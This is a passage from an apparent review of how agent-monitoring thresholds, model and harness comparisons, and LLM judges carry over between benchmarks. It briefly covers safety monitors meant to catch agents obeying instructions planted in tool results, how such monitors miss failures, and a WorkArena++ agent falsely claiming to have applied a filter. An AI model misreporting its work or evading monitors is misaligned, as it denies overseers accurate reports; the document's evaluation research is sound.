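The cost falls whenever *g* is greater than *m* + *r*. For Luna on Pro, *r* is 0.278, and the published figures imply that *g* is about 0.46 and *m* about 0.01. The ratio is then 0.55/0.722, or 0.76, which gives the 24 percent saving mentioned earlier. The number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104.

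StopLoss stopped a third of the Pro runs but avoided 46 percent of the spending, so the runs it stopped were more expensive than average. Part of the saving came from stopping these expensive runs, including some that would have succeeded.

With Claude as the agent, the cost per solved task fell by 30.6 percent on Pro but rose by 0.2 percent on Verified, where StopLoss's checks added cost and it stopped no runs. Ranking runs more accurately doesn't guarantee a saving either. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study (0.747) when judging Claude's runs on Verified, and it stopped only 4.3 percent of successful runs. But its checks cost 44.9 percent of the original running costs, while stopping runs saved only 16.0 percent, so each solved task cost 34.7 percent more.

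### Longer runs meet more checks

Liang and colleagues suggest that successful runs on Pro triggered more false alarms partly because they were longer. Suppose each check has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly stopping a successful run, independently of the other checks. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is then 1 − 0.995^*n*, or about 3 percent for 6 checks and 18 percent for 40.

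In practice, checks on the same run are not independent. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check has a false-alarm rate *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *n* checks can lie anywhere between *p* and *n* × *p*. For 40 checks at 0.5 percent each, the range is 0.5 to 20 percent. The lower end applies if the same few runs trigger false alarms at every check.

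Calibrating on each run's highest score accounts for repeated checks, but only for runs about as long as those in the calibration set. The successful Luna runs had a median of 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, which means three checks on Verified and four on Pro. If three independent checks produce a 1.0 percent false-alarm rate, each contributes about 0.33 percent, and a fourth would raise the total only to 1.3 percent. A 27.8 percent rate over four checks would require 7.8 percent per check, more than twenty times as much. This calculation ignores the few very long runs, but it suggests that higher scores on Pro mattered much more than the extra check.

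On one Verified task from the scikit-learn project, the agent repeatedly tried to recover a stuck terminal, and StopLoss's failure score reached 0.955 at step 20, but the complete run passed. If another benchmark's software environments cause such problems more often, successful runs there will score higher. Liang and colleagues don't report whether this happened on Pro.

Scores may also drift as a run goes on. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) names this as a weakness of its monitor, which applies the same threshold at every step. A benchmark with longer runs could then have both more checks and a higher false alarm rate per check.

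### Thresholds can fail even when AUROC is high

StopLoss ranks runs only modestly well, but even a high AUROC doesn't make a threshold safe. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. The monitors use a model's internal activations to predict whether the agent will carry out the planted instruction. Each case consists of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counts as a false alarm for the case.

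One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5 percent of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two related monitors gave false alarms in 18.7 and 20.0 percent of cases at thresholds meant to give them in 10 percent. Gao considers 38 cases slightly too few for a firm conclusion.

A signal can have such a high AUROC and still detect no unsafe runs at a given threshold. Suppose 8 percent of safe runs score higher than every unsafe run, and the rest score lower than every unsafe run. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5 percent of safe runs is above every unsafe run's score, so it flags no unsafe runs.

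Changes that seem minor can also move the highest scores. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) calibrated a text-similarity rule for flagging agents' replies, which flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. With new request templates and source formats, the rule flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model (7.8 percent) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9 percent). The templates and formats changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

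### An audit of early outcome prediction

A threshold stated as a probability can be checked against outcomes. A predictor that stops runs at 95 percent confidence should be right about 95 percent of the time. Cao (2026) tested this in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* for agents absent from the training data, using a version of EarlyEval without the features based on reference solutions. The main data were 4,989 runs on SWE-bench Verified by ten agents, each a different model.

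Across all ten agents, the predictor's success predictions had an average confidence of 96.6 percent, and 94.6 percent were right. Its failure predictions had an average confidence of 96.1 percent, but only 85.4 percent were right. Of the 52 wrong failure predictions, 25 were about gemini-3-pro, whose recorded runs all succeeded, presumably because the dataset is incomplete. Without that agent, the gap between confidence and accuracy for failure predictions would be about 4 points instead of 11.

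The averages hid larger errors for particular agents. For gpt-5-mini, only 78.3 percent of success predictions were right, 18.6 points below the predictor's confidence.

A different success rate could cause such an error. Suppose the training agents succeed 75 percent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and a new agent succeeds 60 percent of the time (1.5 to 1). If nothing else differs, the predicted odds of success should be halved, so 95 percent confidence becomes 90.5 percent. Cao applied this correction using each agent's true success rate, which nobody would know for a new agent. The correction reduced the gap for gpt-5-mini only from 18.6 to 14.2 points, so the success rate explains little of it.

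Another possible cause was the training data, because when one agent is held out at a time, each agent gets a slightly different predictor. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, Cao therefore trained one predictor on the other eight agents and applied it unchanged to both members of the pair. After the correction for success rates, the median difference between the two agents' gaps was 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 points for failure predictions. Both were below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as a sign of broad differences between agents.

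The predictor made two errors regardless of which other agent was in the pair. It was overconfident about gpt-5-mini's successes in all nine pairs, by a median of 13.8 points, and about claude-opus-4.6's failures in all eight pairs with enough predictions, by 11.1 points. Both errors remained at other thresholds wherever there were enough predictions to measure them.

The pair test can't detect an error that all agents share, because the error would cancel out within each pair. But the overall gaps were small excluding gemini-3-pro, so a large shared error is unlikely. The threshold seems to carry over tolerably for most of these agents, but a team can't tell in advance whether its own agent is an exception.

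Cao then looked for the two errors on TerminalBench, using a predictor trained on that benchmark. Shi and colleagues also train and calibrate EarlyEval separately for each benchmark. At the same 95 percent threshold, Cao's predictor made no success predictions for gpt-5-mini, so Cao could not test for that error. It made 45 failure predictions for claude-opus-4.6, with a corrected gap of 6.2 points and an interval from −10.9 to 25.6, which is compatible with both the original error and no error.

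Cao required at least 20 success predictions from an agent to make an estimate. Only one of the 29 TerminalBench agents had that many, compared with 11 at a threshold of 90 percent. A threshold that stops many successful runs on one benchmark can therefore be almost useless on another, even with a predictor trained on the second one.

### The same error rates can give very different precision

As in the earlier example with six runs, precision falls when the behaviour becomes rarer, even if the error rates stay the same. The drop can be large even for an accurate detector. For example, a detector might have 90 percent sensitivity (recall) and 95 percent specificity, meaning it does not flag 95 percent of the runs without the behaviour.

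If the behaviour occurs in 20 percent of 1,000 runs, the detector flags 180 of the 200 runs that have it and 40 of the 800 that don't, so its precision is 180/220, or 82 percent. If the behaviour occurs in 2 percent of the runs, the detector flags 18 of the 20 that have it and 49 of the 980 that don't, so its precision is 18/67, or 27 percent.

To get back to 82 percent precision with the same sensitivity, the detector could flag only four of those 980 runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent instead of 5 percent. A threshold that strict would usually miss more real cases.

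Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report the precision of a detector of failed customer-service runs. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, its precision is 25 percent if 5 percent of runs fail and 6 percent if 1 percent fail. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first. A ranked list is still useful when most of its entries are false alarms, provided reviewers have time to read enough of it.

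### What recalibration on local runs can repair

A team can keep a monitor and reset its threshold using successful runs from its own tasks. This corrects the false-alarm rate as long as later runs resemble the local ones. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CURA* with an agent that operates a desktop computer. They randomly split 290 successful runs into fitting, calibration and test sets 200 times. The false-alarm rate on the test runs exceeded the 10 percent target in only 4.5 percent of the splits.

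When Kumar and colleagues applied the monitor to runs with a stronger planning model, its AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.717 and its false-alarm rate tripled. Those runs appear to come largely from tasks the original agent had failed, so harder tasks may be partly responsible. They conclude that the threshold must be reset whenever the agent changes in this way.

The number of local runs limits how strict a threshold can be. To be 95 percent sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, a team needs at least 59 independent successful runs, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. A limit of 0.4 percent, as in the rare-behaviour example, would take more than 700 runs. On a benchmark of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a 10 percent limit. Gao therefore set no threshold, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

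Recalibrating the monitor's probabilities does not by itself keep false alarms within the target rate. If a calibrated monitor gives a run a 5 percent chance of success, then one in twenty such runs succeeds. But the false-alarm rate depends on how many successful runs receive such a low score at some point, which calibration doesn't show. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors with recalibrated probabilities still exceeded their false-alarm targets, while thresholds set on each successful run's most suspicious score stayed within them.

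Changing the threshold does not change how StopLoss ranks runs, so reducing false alarms also means catching fewer failures. On Pro, a stricter threshold could cut its false alarm rate from 27.8 to 5 percent. But if the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, StopLoss would catch only about 11 percent of failures, down from 43.5 percent.

Sometimes adjusting the threshold can't help, because in the new setting the signal barely separates failed runs from successful ones or ranks them in the wrong order. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far the text of each customer-service run was from the text of successful runs. This distance had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when another model did. Run length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks, where failed runs were longer, and 0.456 on retail tasks, where they were slightly shorter.

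A monitor can also miss every failure on one kind of task while its overall figures look good. Kumar and colleagues' monitor, with its threshold calibrated for at most 10 percent false alarms, caught 61 percent of failures on tasks involving several applications, 22 percent on browser tasks and none on document or media-player tasks. The failures it missed usually ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident claim of success. Recalibrating on successful runs wouldn't reveal this gap, because those runs contain no failures for the monitor to miss.

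Adding labelled failures helps only if there are enough examples both with and without the failure. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of alignment failures, fitted a separate threshold for each of 31 benchmarks, and the fitted threshold did badly on ten. Four of those ten had only 7 to 27 examples without the failure, and flagging every item on these four already gave an F1 score of 0.82 to 0.97.

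## Whether findings about models and harnesses hold on other benchmarks

Evaluators also use benchmark results to decide which model to buy, whether to change the harness and how much reasoning to pay for. These decisions use averages over many runs and don't need a threshold for single runs, but a finding from one benchmark still may not hold on another.

### Nine models on nine benchmarks

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs the same models on many benchmarks to test whether findings about models and harnesses hold across them. The published study covers 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, and cost about $40,000. In earlier work, only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

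The researchers identified the models that gave the best accuracy for their cost on each benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among them on seven of the nine benchmarks, GPT-5 on four, and Claude Opus 4.1 on only one of the eight it was tested on. A team that chose GPT-5 because of one favourable benchmark could have got better value from other models on five of the nine.

Price affects these results as much as ability does. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million input tokens and Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15. When the researchers counted tokens rather than dollars, Opus 4.1 was among the best on three benchmarks instead of one.

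The choice of harness can also change which models do best. The researchers ran Online Mind2Web with two web harnesses. Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so using only one harness would have favoured one company's models.

Harnesses built for the task usually beat a general-purpose one on two different benchmarks. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

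### Whether more reasoning effort pays

The leaderboard also compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract overstates this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, accuracy would be equal or lower in at least half of the comparisons, so 21 of 36 is weak evidence that higher effort does harm. But it does show that a gain on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a gain on another. For the Claude models, "high" effort meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens.

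A benchmark's rules can determine whether more reasoning raises an agent's score. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes tests by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent using GPT-5.2-Codex scored 53.9 percent at the highest reasoning level and 63.6 percent at the level below it. The benchmark limits the time for each task, and the agent often ran out of time at the highest level. Without a time limit, it might have scored at least as well at the highest level as at the one below.

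### Model against harness on SWE-bench Verified

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude from results on SWE-bench Verified that the model matters more than the harness. Success rates differed by up to 51.5 percentage points among six models in SWE-agent, and by up to 31.5 points among six models in OpenHands. When they kept the model and changed the harness, the gap was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. They infer that harnesses matter less as models improve.

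The trend is less clear than it appears, because the three gaps don't all compare the same harnesses. The gaps of 19.4 and 3.8 points are between SWE-agent and OpenHands, but the gap of 0.9 is between OpenHands and Sonar. Claude 4 Sonnet also solved 76.8 percent of tasks in a harness from the company EPAM, 10.2 points more than in SWE-agent. All 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks, so agents that already solve 79 percent have little room left to differ.

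Mehtiyev and Assunção also measured how often two agents had the same outcome on a task. When the agents used the same model in different harnesses, their outcomes matched on 71 percent of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85 to 88 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet and 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. When they used different models in the same harness, their outcomes matched on 47 to 85 percent of tasks in SWE-agent and 66 to 88 percent in OpenHands.

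Some of this difference comes from unequal success rates. In SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 66.6 percent of tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1 percent, so the two could agree on at most 48.5 percent. The lowest agreement in that harness, 47 percent, is close to that limit and mainly reflects how much stronger one model is. Comparing equally strong agents would be fairer. In OpenHands, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet had nearly equal success rates and could have agreed on almost every task, but no two models there agreed on more than 88 percent. That is below the 93 percent for Opus 4.5, but no lower than the figures for Claude 4 Sonnet across harnesses.

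Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separates the two influences with a statistical model in which

log-odds of solving a task = model effect + harness effect + pair effect − task difficulty.

Models seem to account for more of the variance in ability than harnesses do on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Across 166 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, models accounted for 53 percent of the variance, harnesses for 38 percent and pairs for 9 percent. The pair effect is what a particular combination of model and harness adds or loses beyond their separate effects. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data can hardly separate the effect of a model from that of its harness. Among the 35 submissions where models and harnesses overlapped, the shares were 81, 14 and 5 percent, similar to the 88, 8 and 4 percent on Terminal-Bench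 2.0. The overlapping SWE-bench data are limited, however, and the harness share there could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

Bulut also predicted the success rates of 36 submissions whose model and harness had each appeared before, but never together. The predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the success rates of the same model's other submissions gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing how a harness had done with other models didn't help.

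### The harness gap on other benchmarks

Changing the harness shifts recent models' scores more on other benchmarks than it shifts Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports the gap for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks. The last row of the table shows LangChain's result after it changed only its own harness, Deep Agents.

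| Model | Benchmark | Harnesses | Tasks solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands, Sonar | 78.3%, 79.2% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | SEAL, Claude Code | 45.9%, 55.4% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Harbor-Index | Terminus-2, Codex | 19.5%, 28.0% | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Deep Agents, before and after | 52.8%, 66.5% | 13.7 |

These gaps may be larger than usual. The SWE-bench Pro figure comes from a paper that argues for disclosing harnesses and collects striking examples. GPT-5.5's gap is seven tasks, each attempted once per harness. LangChain's developers chose their changes by studying failures on the same 89 tasks, and Trivedy reports no test on another benchmark. Some changes, such as telling the agent to test its work, could plausibly help elsewhere, but warnings about remaining time probably help only where time is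 short.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, including business operations and software engineering. Stronger models' average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76), as Mehtiyev and Assunção would expect. But these scores include partial credit, which SWE-bench does not give. The share of tasks completed in full is closer to SWE-bench's measure of success, and it still varied by 9.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and by 13.5 points for GLM-5.3.

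The choice of harness can also matter far more on one kind of task than on another. On the 274 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 65.1 in Codex and 67.3 in OpenClaw. On 26 further tasks with images or other non-text material, it scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. Matching harnesses to models helped only a little even on new tasks of the same general kind. When Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on others, full completion was only about 2.6 points higher than with one harness for all models.

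The broader claim that models matter more than harnesses holds across many benchmarks. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its maker's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. However, their models ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and few buyers choose between models that far apart.

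When two models are closely matched, which one scores higher can depend on the harness. On Harbor-Index, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0 percent of tasks in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7 percent in Claude Code. In Terminus-2, GPT-5.5 would have scored just below Claude's 20.7 percent.

Sometimes a harness mainly changes how many tokens a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the harness accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variance in outcomes, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task. But Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

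### How closely benchmark scores agree

A team could use any benchmark to choose a model if models ranked in much the same order on all of them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations on the same 12 benchmarks, using scores that all came from one operator and one harness. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variance.

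Release date explains about half of the variance in that main factor. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. These correlations are therefore less useful to a buyer comparing two models released in the same month.

A single ability score also misses some structure in benchmark results. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average explained 77 percent of the variance and three factors explained 81 percent, but the three factors lost their advantage when the predictors were based on decision trees.

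Larger collections of agent benchmarks show a similar pattern. Shi and colleagues found one dominant factor across their 54 benchmarks, and including a second harness added one more dimension. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks into one ability scale. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with an established index from the research group Epoch AI. But the scale uses only the results from each model's best harness on each benchmark, so it gives little information about how a model performs in an ordinary harness.

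Two benchmarks can produce the same ranking and still have different success rates. When Krsteski and colleagues took the best available result on each task, the average success rate was 97 percent for function calling and 57 percent for office work. The base rate of failure would therefore be very different for a monitor moved from one to the other.

The agreement also seems limited to ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on agent-safety benchmarks and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks. Across the first seven models, safety on one benchmark seemed to come at the expense of safety on another (correlation −0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 across all 18. A model's low rate of misbehaviour on one benchmark is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave on another, and a pattern across a few models can easily be due to chance.

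### Why similar rankings can hide different behaviour

Correlations between benchmarks use one score per model on each benchmark, so they contain no information about what happened in the runs. Suppose three models solve 30, 50 and 70 percent of coding tasks and 20, 40 and 60 percent of web tasks, so they rank in the same order on both. With the same six scores, each model's failed runs could still contain more loops than its successful runs on the coding tasks but fewer on the web tasks. Cho and colleagues found this kind of reversal between SWE-agent and WebArena.

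Models with equal scores can solve different tasks. Krsteski and colleagues cite work by Yang and Wang in which language models with identical accuracy disagreed on 16 to 66 percent of individual items.

Agents with nearly equal scores can also work very differently. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the harness Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 79.2 percent of tasks, and 39.3 percent of its steps were validation, such as running tests. Trae with the model Doubao solved 78.5 percent, but only 0.1 percent of its steps were validation, so a lack of testing is not a useful warning sign for Trae.

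A pattern across models can hold on most benchmarks in one study and reverse in another. On six of the nine benchmarks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, more accurate models tended to use more tokens. In the Harbor study, the three strongest models used fewer tokens on average than the other five at every level of task difficulty. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and either difference could explain the reversal.

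Some behaviours may help everywhere, but by very different amounts. In the leaderboard's transcript review, agents were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed across three benchmarks when they checked their results. Other behaviours may help on one kind of task and hurt on another. Inspecting the right objects first was correlated with success in the Roblox editor, but Shi and colleagues read Gemini's runs on knowledge questions and found that searching the web often led it to replace a correct first idea with a wrong one.

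## How the accuracy of LLM judges varies between benchmarks

Comparing models and harnesses requires knowing which runs succeeded. Many benchmarks have automatic tests for this, but a team with its own tasks often has none and uses an LLM judge instead. The team will usually have picked a judge that agreed with experts on other tasks, so it matters how much that agreement varies between benchmarks.

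### What a judge receives and returns

The designer of an LLM judge has to choose which parts of a run's record to give it. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) built a simple judge for web agents. It receives the user's instruction and, for each step, the page address, the agent's action and the agent's written reasoning. It also receives the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements. The judge writes out its reasoning and then answers fixed questions about whether the agent achieved the goal, did anything unnecessary that could have side effects, or repeated actions without making progress.

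To score the judges, six experts answered the same questions for 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. A second expert labelled one agent's runs on one benchmark, and the two experts agreed on whether a run succeeded 89.3 percent of the time.

The main measure is precision. For these judges, precision and recall treat successful runs as the positive class, rather than failed runs as they would for a monitor.

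### One judge on five web benchmarks

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs. The table shows the results for the judge with the highest overall precision, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree. The run counts, success rates and last column were calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Runs | Successful | Precision | Recall | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
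| WorkArena (basic office tasks) | 64 | 58% | 95% | 95% | 7% |
| WebArena (shops, forums, maps) | 310 | 38% | 70% | 89% | 24% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 276 | 29% | 63% | 86% | 20% |
| WorkArena++ (longer office tasks) | 348 | 15% | 63% | 56% | 6% |
| AssistantBench (live websites) | 108 | 7% | 78% | 88% | 2% |

WorkArena and WorkArena++ use the same office software, but the judge's precision is 95 percent on WorkArena and 63 percent on WorkArena++. The judge accepted about the same small share of failed runs on both, and its precision is lower on WorkArena++ because so few runs there succeeded. Its recall was also worse on WorkArena++, where it rejected almost half of the successful runs.

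The judge's precision is not much higher on WebArena than on WorkArena++, so a team that looked only at precision would not notice that its errors on the two benchmarks are mostly of opposite kinds. On WebArena, it accepted about a quarter of the failed runs and rejected few successful ones.

No judge had the highest precision on every benchmark. GPT-4o led on WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on VisualWebArena and AssistantBench, and an older design built on GPT-4o led on WorkArena and tied with Claude on WorkArena++. These leads are weak evidence that different tasks need different judges, because GPT-4o's lead over Claude on WebArena was under one point, and AssistantBench has only eight successful runs. Precision varied much more between benchmarks. None of the 12 judges reached 65 percent on VisualWebArena, while 11 exceeded 84 percent on WorkArena.

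The best input format depended on the judge's model. For GPT-4o mini, replacing the accessibility tree with a screenshot raised overall precision from 61.5 to 64.5 percent but lowered recall from 86.1 to 78.3 percent. With both inputs, the model's precision was 62.1 percent. For the larger GPT-4o, screenshots lowered precision slightly. Screenshots had mixed effects even on VisualWebArena, where they raised Claude's precision by 3.8 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 2.3.

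A judge's accuracy on one question is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. When asked about side effects, GPT-4o flagged roughly 860 of the 1,106 runs. The experts found side effects in only 72 runs, and GPT-4o's precision was 7.7 percent, barely better than it would have been if GPT-4o had flagged every run.

### Automatic graders also reject valid runs

Lù and colleagues also compared the experts' labels with the web benchmarks' own rules for marking runs. When the rules accepted a run, the experts agreed 83.8 percent of the time, a higher rate than for any LLM judge. But the rules accepted only 55.9 percent of the runs the experts labelled successful. In one WebArena task, for example, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An answer that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails, because the rule accepts only the park's name.

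The rules recognised 92 percent of successes on WorkArena, 54 percent on WebArena and 38 percent on WorkArena++. Anyone who validates a judge against such rules will count some of its correct verdicts as errors, and will do so more often on some benchmarks than on others.

The rules also changed which agent came out ahead. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3 percent of runs and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3 percent, but the rules put Qwen ahead, 29.5 to 25.6 percent. The GPT-4o judge also put Qwen ahead, 52.6 to 50.0 percent, and it made the same reversal on WorkArena++.

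Rules that check the state of the device can work much better than rules that match text. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules of AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, recognised 87.2 percent of successes with a precision of 98.6 percent.

### Newer judges on phone tasks

The web results date from April 2025, and their judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. The mobile study, from August 2026, includes somewhat newer models. Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs by four agents on six benchmarks of Android phone tasks, had two to four people label each run, and then combined six judging methods with five models. Most of the methods are named after the earlier benchmarks they come from. The table gives the percentage of runs that each judge classified correctly.

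| Method and main input | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena: actions and screen text | 84.6 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| A3: final screen only | 81.5 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| A3: checks sub-goals one by one | 80.0 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| SPA-Bench: all screenshots, taps marked | 80.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 84.7 |
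| AgentRewardBench: final screen, step summary | 84.9 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| Simple baseline: actions, up to 48 screenshots | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 86.0 |

The simple baseline is best with three models and the AgentRewardBench method with two, but the gap between first and second place could be due to chance with every model. The choice of method still matters, because the SPA-Bench method beats the AgentRewardBench method by almost 8 points with GPT-5-mini but trails it by almost 5 with Qwen. A team that changes its judge's model may therefore also need to change its method.

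A judge's precision depends partly on the share of runs that succeeded, so higher precision on the phone runs than on the web runs doesn't show that judges have improved. Qwen2.5-VL appears in both studies, and with the AgentRewardBench method its precision was 64.3 percent on the web runs and 79.9 percent on the phone runs. But 53 percent of the phone runs succeeded, compared with 27 percent of the web runs, and Qwen accepted a larger share of the failed runs on phones (27 percent against 18). Comparing models on the same phone runs is fairer, and there Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 13 percent of the failed runs and recognised 92 percent of the successful ones.

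A judge built for one benchmark was sometimes the most accurate on another. SPA-Bench's method, run with GPT-5-mini, had the highest accuracy on SPA-Bench and also on A3, where it beat A3's own two methods. AndroidArena's text-based method did best on AndroidLab, whose runs are short and contain a lot of text.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the choice of a judge carries over. They picked the most accurate of the 30 judges on five benchmarks and tried it on the sixth, repeating this for each benchmark. The chosen judge was on average 2.2 points, and at most 4.5 points, less accurate than the best judge for the new benchmark. Its accuracy varied more, from 85.7 percent on A3 to 94.9 percent on AndroidLab. So a team can probably reuse its choice of judge on similar tasks, but the error rate may change.

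Using a judge on a less similar task may be riskier. WebJudge-7B, which its developers fine-tuned to judge web runs, classified 76.3 percent of the phone runs correctly, just below the worst of the 30 judges. The same judging procedure with GPT-5-mini reached 87.6 percent. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the web training, because WebJudge-7B is also much smaller than most of the other models.

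### How judge errors change agent rankings

The choice of judge moved entries by up to 13 places in a ranking of 24, where each entry is one of the four agents on one of the six benchmarks. Large moves are easier here than in an ordinary leaderboard because an entry can rise simply if the judge is more lenient on its benchmark than on the others.

Two judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors and differ in how closely their rankings match the human one. The SPA-Bench method with Qwen classified 80.1 percent of runs correctly. It accepted almost every successful run and about 40 percent of the failed ones, so its estimates of success rates were off by 17 points on average. But its ranking stayed close to the human one (rank correlation 0.92), presumably because it inflated most scores. The AndroidArena method with Claude was 79.0 percent accurate but rejected a third of the successful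 runs. Its estimates of success rates were off by 15 points, and its rank correlation with the human ranking was only 0.69.

Across the 30 judges, a higher F1 score went with ranking agents more like humans did (correlation 0.90), but precision was unrelated to ranking quality (0.00). Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure partly because developers use judges to select successful runs as training data, where failed runs accepted by mistake do harm. F1 is probably the better measure for choosing a judge to compare agents. The correlations may be somewhat inflated because they come from the same runs used to score the judges.

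### Why judges get the same runs wrong

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five borrowed methods misjudged, to find out what makes a run hard to judge. There were 48 such runs when the judge used GPT-5-mini and 78 when it used Qwen.

| Cause of the error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| *Successful runs rejected* | | |
| The agent finished the task before the last screen | 12 | 1 |
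| The benchmark's idea of success was unfamiliar | 9 | 4 |
| The change was not visible on any screen | 7 | 1 |
| No screen confirmed a final action | 2 | 1 |
| *Failed runs accepted* | | |
| The screen only looked right | 8 | 17 |
| Part of the task was missing | 5 | 27 |
| The agent broke a condition, such as "nearest" | 5 | 27 |

GPT-5-mini errs mostly by rejecting successful runs, and Qwen errs mostly by accepting failed ones. Qwen's accuracy would therefore probably drop more on a benchmark with many detailed conditions, and GPT-5-mini's would probably drop more on one where successful runs leave little visible evidence of success.

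Some of these errors occur because the judge and the benchmark apply different criteria for finishing a task. One phone task asks the agent to "start chatting in message". The benchmark counts the task as done when the agent opens a new conversation, but judges required a sent message. The mismatch can also make a judge too lenient. In a VisualWebArena task, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described it as purchased. Someone who uses a judge on a new benchmark may need to give it that benchmark's criteria for finishing a task.

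### Letting the judge inspect the environment

In other cases the record lacks the evidence needed to judge the result. One phone agent added songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result. Another typed a note under the right file name without saving it, and judges accepted the text on the screen as evidence of success. The agent's own account can also mislead a judge. In a WorkArena++ run, after several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter, and the judge accepted the claim.

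More screenshots help a judge assess tasks that the agent finishes before the last screen. Giving the simple baseline up to 48 screenshots instead of only the final one made it 2 to 7 points more accurate, depending on the model. But extra screenshots don't help a judge detect that the agent never saved a file.

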